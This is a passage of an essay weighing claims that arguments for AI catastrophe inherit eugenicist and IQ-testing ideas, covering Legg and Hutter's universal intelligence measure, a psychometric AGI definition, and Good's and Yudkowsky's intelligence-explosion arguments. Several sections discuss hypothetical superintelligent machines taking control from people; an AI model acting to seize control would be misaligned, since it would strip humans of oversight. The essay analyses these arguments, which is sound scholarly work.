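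Brennan's essay is mostly about whether longtermism is dangerous and does not discuss eugenics or IQ. So it weakens the step from "this person worries about AI" to "this person belongs to the bundle", but it doesn't affect the evidence about IQ. The lineage is also hard to use against AI risk. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's boosters and its doomers to common origins. If that's right, the belief that AI will save us and the belief that it will kill us have the same ancestry, so we can't use that ancestry to tell which is wrong.

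*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) makes the newest version of the descent claim. It says the seven movements rely on "first-wave eugenicist conceptions of IQ and intelligence", and cites Gebru and Torres for the lineage. It then examines 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none make it central.

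These figures depend partly on how Silva and Oduro defined their categories, which they acknowledge was their main design decision. They had a language model assign each paper to exactly one category based on its title and abstract. They defined AI ethics to include discrimination and AI safety to cover dangers such as misuse and loss of control, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would count as ethics. Eight papers is still strikingly low, since a safety paper could have mentioned race in passing. The number supports their complaint that safety researchers neglect harms to Black people, but it doesn't show why, and a shared descent from eugenics is only one possible reason.

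A critic who wants direct evidence that the idea came from IQ testing could look at how AI researchers define intelligence and whom they cite. If it did, readers would know which assumptions to check, such as whether one number can describe a mind.

### Resemblance

Two arguments can have the same structure without either coming from the other. Eugenicists ranked people on a single scale of intelligence and concluded that those near the top should run society. The resemblance claim is that AI risk writers do the same with people and machines.

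Cave's paper is largely about this pattern. He asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for, and leaves aside what intelligence is. He treats intelligence as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a king cruel, for example, describes what he does and also condemns him. In Cave's account, calling people intelligent has described their minds and also supported their claim to be in charge.

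Cave finds the idea in Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, and in Aristotle. Plato was proposing something new, whereas Aristotle was defending the society he lived in. Aristotle held that people with more reason were natural masters and people without it natural slaves, which put educated men above labourers, women and animals. Through most of the Christian era, Europeans put piety above cleverness and justified kings by God or inheritance. From the seventeenth century, republicans needed a replacement for hereditary rule and colonists needed a justification for taking other people's land, and both appealed to superior intellect. Cave also describes a shift from a "mind" that every human has in full to a faculty that some people have more of than others, which made it possible to rank people by it. He links this shift to the rise of the word "intelligence" in the nineteenth and twentieth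 centuries, though some earlier writers had already implied such differences of degree.

Cave then suggests five ways in which this history may affect the debate about AI:

- People in the field treat intelligence as the root of everything good.
- This emphasis may keep women and Black people out of the field.
- It encourages the hope that AI will master nature, including the climate.
- It draws attention to the jobs of lawyers and doctors and away from poorer people.
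- It feeds the fear of superintelligence.

He presents these as lines of enquiry and does little in the paper to test them. He takes no stance on the science of general intelligence and says that ideologues' use of it doesn't discredit psychometrics as a whole. He doesn't ask anyone to stop using the word "intelligence", a suggestion he calls "quixotic".

The first half of the resemblance, the ranking, is easy to find. When Rolling Stone asked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about bias in language models, he answered that a more serious threat was digital intelligence that might "replace us as the apex intelligence". Silva and Oduro quote this answer as an example of misplaced priorities, but it is also an example of ranking, because "apex" implies an order.

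The second half fits less well. Aristotle said that the more intelligent *ought* to rule, whereas AI risk writers say that a more capable machine *could* take control, and that this would be a catastrophe. The same distinction appears in Cave's own history, where he writes that European powers used their superior technology to conquer other peoples and also cited it as proof that they deserved to. The argument for AI risk depends only on the claim that superior capability can make conquest possible, and it treats conquest as something to prevent. Someone who thought that a superintelligent machine deserved to govern because of its intelligence would be much closer to Aristotle.

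Resemblance can also be too easy to find. Yarden Katz, a historian of AI at the University of Michigan, recounts how Howard Knox, a surgeon at the Ellis Island immigration station, boasted in 1914 that testing prevented the "contamination of our racial stock" (Katz 2022). A 2021 report by the online education company Coursera ranks over a hundred countries by skill in data science and business. In a passage reproduced in *Readings on the racist, pseudoscientific history of psychometrics and intelligence-testing*, Katz calls this ranking "an extensive intelligence hierarchy". But whether it is like Knox's testing depends on what people do with it. Ranking is not objectionable in itself, since football leagues also rank their teams, but it would be fair to object if a country's place on the list decided who gets hired.

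Cave's point about value seems to me the most telling part of the resemblance, though it should be kept separate from the question of power. Hawking and his co-authors credited human intelligence with everything civilisation has to offer. Cave replies that this would have seemed false for most of the past two thousand years. In the eighteenth century, for example, people put industriousness and frugality first. He quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism. Hawking's claim could be true if "intelligence" covered every human talent, but that is not what psychologists test.

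The paper *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) questions the value of intelligence on different grounds. It points out that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence, that mass extinctions have not spared the cleverest species, and that only general intelligence creates threats to the species that has it. These points count against the view that more intelligence is always better, but they don't reassure someone worried about AI, who already thinks that a great deal of intelligence could be dangerous.

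The resemblance does expose a step that AI risk writers need to defend, the one from "cleverer" to "in control". Someone raised on the idea that the clever naturally end up in charge may not notice that this step needs an argument. Among people, the cleverest often aren't in control. Physicists rarely run countries, and politicians get a long way on money, allies and stamina. A machine might be different, since it could copy itself and work without sleep, but these advantages are separate from intelligence, and a writer has to argue for each of them.

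### Motive

The motive claim is that people fear superintelligent machines because the machines threaten their status. These people owe their status to a reputation for intelligence, and they believe that the more intelligent rightly dominate the less intelligent. By that standard a superintelligent machine would outrank them, so they would fear it even if it weren't dangerous.

Cave makes most of this argument but not the last step. He thinks that since Aristotle's ideas are part of Western culture, "it is understandable that we fear intelligent machines will enslave us". He cites the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who observed in 2016 that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence belonged to affluent white men. Cave argues that these men had the most to lose, because a cleverer machine would force them to give up either their position or the ideology that had justified it. People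 outside this elite might worry less, because others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

In an extract from *The Genetic Lottery*, Harden (2021), a psychologist who studies genetics, quotes the historian Daniel Kevles, who wrote that eugenicists "identified human worth with the qualities they presumed themselves to possess". These were the qualities that got people through schools and universities. It would hardly be surprising if some people in the technology industry followed this precedent and imagined the worst possible rival as an even better version of themselves.

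Cave also has some evidence that the industry's high regard for intelligence has consequences. A 2015 study by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields whose members think success takes brilliance, and computer science tends towards that view. In another study, managers in organisations that said they rewarded merit favoured men over equally good women.

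None of this shows that status anxiety produces the fear of AI. Andreessen is rich, white, male and successful in an industry that admires intelligence, and he expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history. So the supposed motive doesn't separate people who fear AI from people who are eager for it. It might even explain complacency, because a man proud of his mind has a reason to deny that a machine could outdo it.

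Crawford's observation also needs a comparison. Cave reports that women held between a fifth and a third of the technical jobs at several leading AI companies. In a field like that, the loudest voices on almost any subject will be men's, including those dismissing the danger. A proper test would compare how worried people are among those who know equally much about AI but differ in how much their status depends on their intellect. Critics have motives too, since researchers who study discrimination compete for money and attention with those who study catastrophe.

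The motive claim is more convincing about priorities. Self-interest can easily affect which of many real dangers a person spends time on. Cave's example is newspapers' attention to whether AI will replace lawyers, when research suggests that already marginalised people are more likely to suffer from automated systems. The worry about lawyers' jobs could be accurate and still get too much coverage.

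### When an origin bears on truth

The obvious reply to all three of these claims is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim true or false by its origin alone. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him while he dozed by the fire and imagined a snake biting its own tail. This was a poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists had better ones later. ("Genetic" here means "to do with origins" and has no connection with genes.)

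But origins do sometimes matter. If you read the time from a clock and then learn that it stopped last week, you should no longer be confident that it is ten past four. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument:

1. Some process led a person to hold a belief.
2. The process would have led to that belief whether or not it was true.
3. The person has no other good evidence for it.
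4. So the person has no good reason to hold it.

The conclusion is about the person's reasons for believing it is ten past four. The belief may still be true, since a stopped clock is right twice a day. The conclusion also depends heavily on step 3, because if the church bells have just struck four, it no longer matters much that the clock has stopped.

Two ideas from the history of race science show how this works. Galton introduced correlation in 1888, in a paper on bodily measurements that followed years of research on heredity. He found, for example, that men's heights and forearm lengths correlated at about 0.8. His follower Karl Pearson, also a eugenicist, gave the method the formula people use today. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page of further reading, recommends an article by Aubrey Clayton on how eugenics shaped statistics.

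Anyone can check correlation, whatever Galton's reasons for liking it. A debunker could say that he wanted a tool for studying inheritance and would have liked correlation whether or not it was any good, and that may be true. But a eugenicist and an anti-racist who start with the same list of heights and forearms will calculate the same figure. The method also works just as well against its inventors' views. William Bagley used a correlation to attack Carl Brigham's conclusions about race when he showed that army recruits from states with better schools scored higher on Alpha.

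Craniometry had a similar origin. Its practitioners measured skulls, took their size as a sign of mental ability, and used the results to support racial and social rankings they already believed in. A critic in 1840 would have been right to distrust them, because they would probably have reported that Europeans had the best heads whatever the skulls were like. But the critic would have needed measurements to know that skull size was a bad guide to ability. Cave says the enterprise had "collapsed under the weight of the facts" by the middle of the nineteenth century, which seems early, as the French surgeon Paul Broca was still a leading practitioner in the 1870s.

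A researcher trained in Galton's statistics helped to discredit craniometry, an older branch of race science. In 1901 Alice Lee, who worked with Pearson at University College London, published estimates of the skull capacity of distinguished anatomists, university staff and women students. Some of the anatomists had smaller skulls than some of the students, and she found no useful connection between skull size and intellectual distinction. Modern brain scans do find a weak correlation between brain volume and test scores, of around 0.2 to 0.3. That means the two share 4–9% of their variance, which is far too little to judge anyone's intelligence by the size of their head.

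Correlation and craniometry both came from people who wanted to rank human beings, but correlation held up when people checked it and craniometry didn't. A method's origins don't determine whether its later uses are good, either. *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019) notes that employers and developmental psychologists still use intelligence tests, despite what eugenicists did with the early ones. A school that uses one to find children who need extra help is doing what Binet wanted.

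It is still reasonable to ask about origins. Hereditarians also like to say that science should be judged without regard to anyone's values. *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (2024) argues that a reply to Bird and colleagues' 2024 criticism of racial hereditarianism uses this ideal as a weapon to defend race science. An accusation of the genetic fallacy can serve the same purpose when someone uses it to avoid questions about who paid for a study or why the same researchers keep getting the same answer. The answers to those questions can't show that a result is false, but they can give other scientists a reason to repeat the work before relying on it.

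For AI risk, then, a lot depends on why a given person believes in it. Many people can't assess the arguments and worry because Hinton or some other expert worries. If they learned that experts with his background would fear intelligent machines whatever the facts, they should trust his fear less. But if someone has followed the argument step by step, a critic would have to find a fault in one of the steps.

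### Dependence

The dependence claim says where the fault is:

1. The argument for AI risk concludes that a system more intelligent than people could take control from them.
2. "More intelligent" makes sense only if minds fall on a single scale.
3. Minds do not fall on a single scale.
4. So the argument fails.

None of these steps relies on history. The objection would be just as strong if Galton had taken the idea of a scale from a campaigner against slavery. And if minds did fall on a single scale, the fact that eugenicists said so first would not affect the argument for AI risk. So only the dependence claim would directly defeat the argument. Evidence about ancestors, likenesses or motives can lead a reader to look for a weak premise, but someone still has to show that the premise is weak and that the argument needs it.

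AI risk writers might need a scale for several reasons. The simplest is to make the comparison "smarter than us". They have little need for a scale here, because some comparisons hold whatever weights are used, as when Cara beat Ada and Ben in both subjects.

Another reason is the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that AI systems will improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that such predictions sometimes rely on putting intelligences in a linear order. A forecaster who plots intelligence against time as an exponential curve needs that order for the vertical axis.

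An exponential curve needs more than a ranking. Suppose four successive systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8, doubling every year. If the numbers record only which system is ahead, a forecaster could just as well label the systems 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the curve would become a straight line. To say that intelligence is doubling, the forecaster has to know what twice as much intelligence is. IQ scores can't show this because they only place people relative to one another, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. A forecast about something countable, such as how many software faults a system can repair in a day, avoids the problem, but the forecaster would need a further argument to reach conclusions about politics or war.

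The scale is perhaps most useful to AI risk writers because it lets them infer one ability from another. Among people, scores on different tests correlate, so a high score on one is some evidence of high scores on others. If that held for machines, a system that was brilliant at mathematics would probably be good at persuasion too, and a writer could predict dangerous abilities before anyone had seen them. Spearman found his correlations among schoolboys, and they can't show whether abilities go together in machines. Without this inference, a writer has to find evidence for each dangerous ability separately, which makes the argument longer and perhaps less certain but doesn't refute it.

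A critic who claims that the case for AI risk depends on ranking minds on a line therefore has to show that every reasonable version of the case needs that ranking, because a single version that works without it would refute the claim. Finding a famous author who ranks minds this way isn't enough, since that author may have put a sound argument badly.

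## Definitions of machine intelligence taken from psychology

Several of the best-known definitions of intelligence in AI research cite psychologists, which gives some support to the claim that the case for AI risk inherits hereditarian ideas. One of the texts they cite is a statement that a group of professors issued in 1994 to defend the research behind *The Bell Curve*. But an AI researcher can borrow wording or the structure of a test from psychology without inheriting hereditarianism, which would require accepting that differences in intelligence are largely hereditary.

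### A statement in the Wall Street Journal

In the autumn of 1994, while reviewers were attacking *The Bell Curve*, Linda Gottfredson of the University of Delaware offered the Wall Street Journal an essay on what she saw as growing misinformation about intelligence. The features editor, David Brooks, didn't want the essay but said he would consider a short statement of what experts regarded as mainstream, if 10 to 15 of them signed it. It had to reach him within two weeks to be timely.

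The *Wall Street Journal* published Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* on 13 December 1994 with 52 signatures. Gottfredson had drafted its 25 numbered conclusions, asked half a dozen leading researchers to check them, and faxed the text to academics with a yes-or-no reply form. They couldn't change the wording, and she didn't tell them whom else she had asked. In 1997, when the journal *Intelligence* reprinted the statement, she described how she had collected the signatures.

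Gottfredson invited 131 people to sign the statement and received 100 replies by the deadline. Of these, 52 signed and 48 declined. Eleven of those who declined said they didn't know enough to judge whether the statement represented the mainstream. Gottfredson sorted the other 37 by their comments. Eleven disagreed with some or all of the content, including four who rejected the idea of general intelligence itself. Sixteen seemed to accept the content but disliked the presentation, feared for their funding or had another reason not to sign. Ten gave no explanation.

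Gottfredson concluded that the statement came from "the solid scientific center" of the field. She was right that people could refuse to sign without disagreeing, but they could also sign without agreeing with every item, and she accepted that many signers would have written it somewhat differently. She had also chosen whom to ask, and only two in five of them signed.

The signers were a mixed group. Arthur Jensen signed, as did J. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn, who argued that racial gaps in IQ were partly genetic and who each later became president of the Pioneer Fund. Other signers included the ecologist Garrett Hardin and John Carroll, who had reanalysed hundreds of sets of test scores to map human abilities. The geneticist Robert Plomin, who also signed, stood by the statement's basic facts in 2015 but called some of Herrnstein and Murray's interpretations "quite bizarre".

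Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, counted only ten experts in measurement among the 52 signatories. He had refused to sign, and so had Robert Sternberg, who thought that intelligence had creative and practical sides as well as an analytical one. Gottfredson relied heavily on Pioneer Fund money, according to *Linda Gottfredson*, a profile from the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group.

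The signers put the average IQ of white Americans at about 100 and that of Black Americans at about 85, and they said the tests were not biased against native-born English speakers. They put the heritability of IQ among individuals between 0.4 and 0.8. But they wrote that there was "no definitive answer" to why the group averages differed, and they warned readers not to assume that whatever makes individuals differ also makes groups differ, which is the lesson of Lewontin's trays. They added that most experts thought environment was important but that "genetics could be involved too". This left open a genetic explanation, which, according to Bird and colleagues, the scientific consensus now rejects. Campbell thought the order of the items led readers towards a genetic explanation, whether or not Gottfredson intended it.

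AI researchers were interested in the opening item, which defines intelligence as a "very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Nothing in this definition concerns genes or race. The link to IQ comes only in the next item, where the signers assert that intelligence tests measure this capability well. A writer can quote the definition without accepting the other 24 items.

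### From the statement to AI research

The statement reached AI research through Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) lists it in the references. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007) quotes the statement's opening sentence as one of some 70 definitions by dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. It credits the sentence to a "common statement with 52 expert signatories", without mentioning the people who declined to sign or what the statement's other items were about.

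Several other people in the collection are part of the history of hereditarianism, including Terman, Yerkes, Jensen, and Herrnstein and Murray, whose whole entry is "cognitive ability". But the collection also includes Anne Anastasi, who denied that intelligence is a single ability, and Howard Gardner, who argued that there are several intelligences. Legg and Hutter were surveying what people had written, so including a definition did not mean they endorsed it.

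Legg and Hutter (2007) developed their own definition in *Universal Intelligence* from ten existing ones that they thought took a similar view. One is by Binet. Another is by David Wechsler, whose widely used tests borrowed from the Stanford-Binet and from Army Alpha. A third comes from a task force of the American Psychological Association. Its eleven members included three people who had signed Gottfredson's statement and also Sternberg, who had refused. Sternberg's own definition, skill in achieving whatever you want to achieve in life, is also on the list.

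Legg and Hutter found three features common to the ten definitions. Intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with an environment, it helps that individual succeed at some goal, and it works in situations the individual could not have fully anticipated. They combined these into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

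They turned to Gottfredson's definition only after that, and considered it "fairly mainstream" because 52 experts had signed it. They argued that it fitted theirs, since reasoning, planning and learning all help an agent achieve goals. But they left these abilities out of their own definition because another kind of agent might succeed through abilities that people don't have.

So Gottfredson's wording supported a definition that Legg and Hutter had already assembled from other sources. They also cited her statement to support the claims that experts broadly agree on what intelligence is and that standard tests, when properly used, all measure roughly the same thing. They took nothing from it about heredity. They mentioned race only to explain why debates about intelligence become so heated, and they offered no view on whether races differ.

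Legg and Hutter also rejected IQ as a measure for machines. IQ is relative to a group, and they pointed out that some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others. The group would also keep changing as technology improved, so an unchanged program would lose IQ points every time a better one came out. They therefore wanted an absolute measure, which would give a program the same score whatever other programs existed.

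Legg and Hutter's account of their measure gives a further reason to doubt that it descends from IQ testing. In their abstract, they present the work as starting from psychologists' definitions, which they distilled and turned into mathematics. But later in the paper they explain that the measure began with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already described. He had worked out how an ideal decision-maker would act in an unknown environment and had defined an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top. The measure came from that ordering. The definitions from psychology seem to have served mainly to show that the quantity deserved the name "intelligence".

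Gottfredson's sentence reached a much larger audience in 2023, when Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about OpenAI's new language model, GPT-4. *The General Intelligence of Robots*, a critic's blog post, objects to the paper citing her statement for a definition of general intelligence. The blogger points out that in AI the phrase usually means being able to use what one knows on many different tasks, while in psychology it often means g. The blogger warns that someone who confuses the two meanings, and so thinks of intelligence as one thing, may expect a larger version of a fluent language model to do everything a brain does.

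This is a good reason to keep the two meanings apart, but researchers can use the definition without confusing them, because it is a list of abilities and they can check a program for each. The citation matters more because it gives the definition authority. Readers who see that 52 experts signed it may well assume that psychologists in general agreed on it, and those who look it up will read about the average IQs of races. Researchers who wanted a respectable source could have cited the American Psychological Association's task force, whose definition covers much the same abilities.

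### The universal intelligence formula

To turn their one-sentence definition into a number, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent acting in an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward replaces instructions, an idea they took from research on animals, which can't be told the purpose of an experiment. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what is rewarded differs between environments. The total reward in any environment can't exceed 1. For example, a guessing game might give a reward of 1/2 for a correct first guess, 1/4 for a correct second guess, and so on.

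The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results over all computable environments, which are those that a computer program could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

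The environments need unequal weights because there are infinitely many of them, and equal weights would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Part of their case for this comes from intelligence tests. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Testers mark 58 wrong because they expect people to look for the simplest rule. *Universal Intelligence* therefore takes a standard for good reasoning from IQ testing, but that standard has no connection with heredity.

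Some agents get the scores one would expect. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A simple program that learns by trial and error scores higher, and AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score and suggested that some machine learning algorithms might not be far behind us. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment, but a tester could in principle estimate one from a sample of environments.

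Legg and Hutter listed direct comparison of agents "on a single scale" as an advantage of their measure. An agent's score depends heavily on the weight given to each environment. Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game that takes 1 bit to describe and a trading game that takes 3. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the guessing game and 0.2 in the trading game, and agent B's is 0.2 in the guessing game and 0.9 in the trading game. A scores 0.475 and B scores 0.2125, but they would tie if the two games had equal weights.

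- A scores 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.475.
- B scores 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.2125.

Agent A is more than twice as intelligent on this measure. If the trading game takes 1 bit and the guessing game takes 3, the weights swap and so do the scores, although neither agent has changed. The head teacher faced the same problem with Ada and Ben.

A game's description length depends on the language used to describe it. In Legg and Hutter's formula, that language is set by a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. The trading game would have a very short description on a machine with a built-in command for trading. Mathematicians have shown that switching reference machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A 100-bit translator hardly matters when K is the complexity of a file a million bits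 long. But K is an exponent in the formula, so 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In the example, two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the machine was simple. They also described their measure of intelligence as free of subjective criteria, which is hard to reconcile with that admission.

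Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how serious the problem can be. They considered an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. With a suitable reference machine, this environment can have 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that starts with the right action then scores more than 0.999, and any agent that starts with the wrong one scores less than 0.001, regardless of how either would do in other environments.

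Leike and Hutter proved that for any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine under which it scores arbitrarily close to zero on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence while other agents score close to 1. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost at the top under some reference machine. They called the measure "entirely subjective". Hutter had co-invented it, so hostility to the project is unlikely to explain their conclusion.

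A defender of the measure can say that these reference machines are rigged, but would then need to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and they report that nobody has found a satisfactory test for naturalness. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects on a more basic level, rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

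Cara ranks above Ada and Ben whatever the weights, because she beat them both in every subject. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another in this way across all computable environments. For any two agents that ever behave differently, some environment treats them alike until their actions differ, and from then on gives the first the maximum reward and the second nothing. Another environment does the opposite. It's as if the school reports had to cover every imaginable subject, even one in which the examiner gives full marks only to pupils called Ada. One agent can dominate another only on a shorter list of environments, and someone has to choose that list.

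*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its fourteen authors, still uses the idea of a single continuum. It describes a "continuum of machine intelligence" that ends in what it calls Universal AI. It places superintelligence between human-level AI and that endpoint, and describes it as a system more intelligent than large organisations of people. However, the report estimates the speed of progress by extrapolating the growth of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. People can count these quantities, so the estimates don't depend on the formula or on anything from psychology.

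### A definition of AGI built from human tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows much more directly from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI whose range and level of mental skill at least equal those of a well-educated adult, and uses psychologists' tests to work out which abilities such an adult has. Its 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI; Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of that risk; and Kevin McGrew, a psychometrician who helped to develop the theory of human abilities that the definition uses.

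That theory is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, separated fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge. Horn added more broad abilities. Carroll arranged abilities in a hierarchy with g at the top, which is now the usual model.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has many ties to hereditarian ideas. Cattell and Carroll both signed Gottfredson's statement. Cattell also wrote a book in 1937 warning that the less intelligent were having too many children, and he favoured eugenic remedies. Horn, however, did not believe in g. The theory rests on more than a century of factor analysis, which other researchers can repeat whatever they think of Cattell's politics.

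Hendrycks and colleagues took ten components from the theory's broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

| Component (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
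| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, such as a story or a user's preferences. Testers judge each component separately because a roundabout solution to a task might otherwise hide a system's weakness. The scores are from 2025 and apply only to these two models.

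Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed the structure of a test. They kept the list of broad abilities and many of the narrow ones beneath them, and they adapted the kinds of task that psychologists use to measure them. They made no claim about heredity, which would make little sense for a program without genes or parents. They also didn't use g, and they weighted every component equally to reward breadth.

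Different weights would give quite different totals. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97%. If storing new memories counted for half the total and the other nine components shared the rest, it would score about 32%. So 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 had 57% of a person's intelligence, or that developers had done 57% of the work.

The comparison between the two models is much more secure. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven components and the same on the other three, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The component scores alone support this ranking, and combining them into a single number adds nothing to it.

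The scores also can't go above the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, and a system that could prove theorems beyond any living mathematician would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI systems are far better than people at some specific tasks, but they were trying to define human-level AI, so their scale can't rank superintelligent systems or measure how far they exceed people.

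Legg and Hutter objected in 2007 to an earlier proposal to test machines with human intelligence tests. They thought such tests were centred on human beings and relied on the assumption that anyone who can solve a number puzzle has other abilities too. This may not hold for a computer, which might get a respectable IQ with a bundle of tricks for solving puzzles and be useless at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best evaluations available at the time. But their ten components still come from studies of how people differ, and a machine's most important abilities might lie elsewhere. A system that could not hear and reacted slowly would lose up to 20 points, but it might still write software, make plans and persuade people better than any human being.

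## How AI risk writers rank minds

The best-known writers on AI risk have all ranked minds somewhere in their work. A ranking is a premise of their argument if the conclusion no longer follows without it, and otherwise it is an illustration.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing, made an early version of the argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought that humanity's survival depended on building the machine early, but that people would be safe only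 if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's definition compares ability profiles, although his phrase "far behind" suggests a single scale. His machine beats every person at every intellectual activity, so it dominates them as Cara dominated Ada and Ben. Leike and Hutter's proof against dominance doesn't apply, because his definition covers only things that people do with their minds.

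The definition is also broader than the argument requires. An explosion requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, even if it is bad at other things, such as poetry. Good relied on something closer to a scale of intelligence when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no argument for this claim, which assumes that superhuman ability is more of the same thing as ordinary ability.

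The only number Good gave for an ultraintelligent machine was an estimate of its monetary value. Someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that the value could be positive or negative.

### From a mouse to Einstein

A drawing in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* looks much more like what the critics describe. He says that in everyday life people picture a scale of intelligence that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, and he replaces it with a longer line. A mouse and a chimpanzee come first, the village idiot and Einstein are almost together a little further along, and the line continues a long way to the right.

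Yudkowsky puts the two people close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He allows that Einstein may have "some minor genetic differences", which he compares to engine tweaks, but he says the "brain-design-distance" from either of them to a chimpanzee is far greater. When he showed the line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he thought of that end as the place for computers the size of planets. He admits that he got the idea of such computers from science fiction and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

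The drawing puts minds on a single scale, and one of its labels, "idiot", was a technical term that the hereditarian Henry Goddard applied to people with a mental age below about three. Yudkowsky's remark about engine tweaks also mentions Einstein's genes but not his schooling. But hereditarians needed the differences between people to be large and important, and on this scale they are tiny. The gap that Lewis Terman found between upper-class and working-class children would be too small to see.

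In the essay, Yudkowsky uses the line to argue that minds could be far more intelligent than Einstein's. He could make the same point without it. A machine that solved in an hour a problem that took Einstein ten years would show that such minds are possible, without anyone having to place a mouse on the line.

He and others also use the line as a premise in arguments about how fast AI will improve. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, explained the reasoning in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Suppose a forecaster expects AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030 and an ordinary person in 2040. If the steps are equal, AI will match Einstein in 2050. But if the last step is tiny, AI could match Einstein almost as soon as it matches an ordinary person, and people would get hardly any warning. The forecast depends on the distances between minds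 on the line as well as their order.

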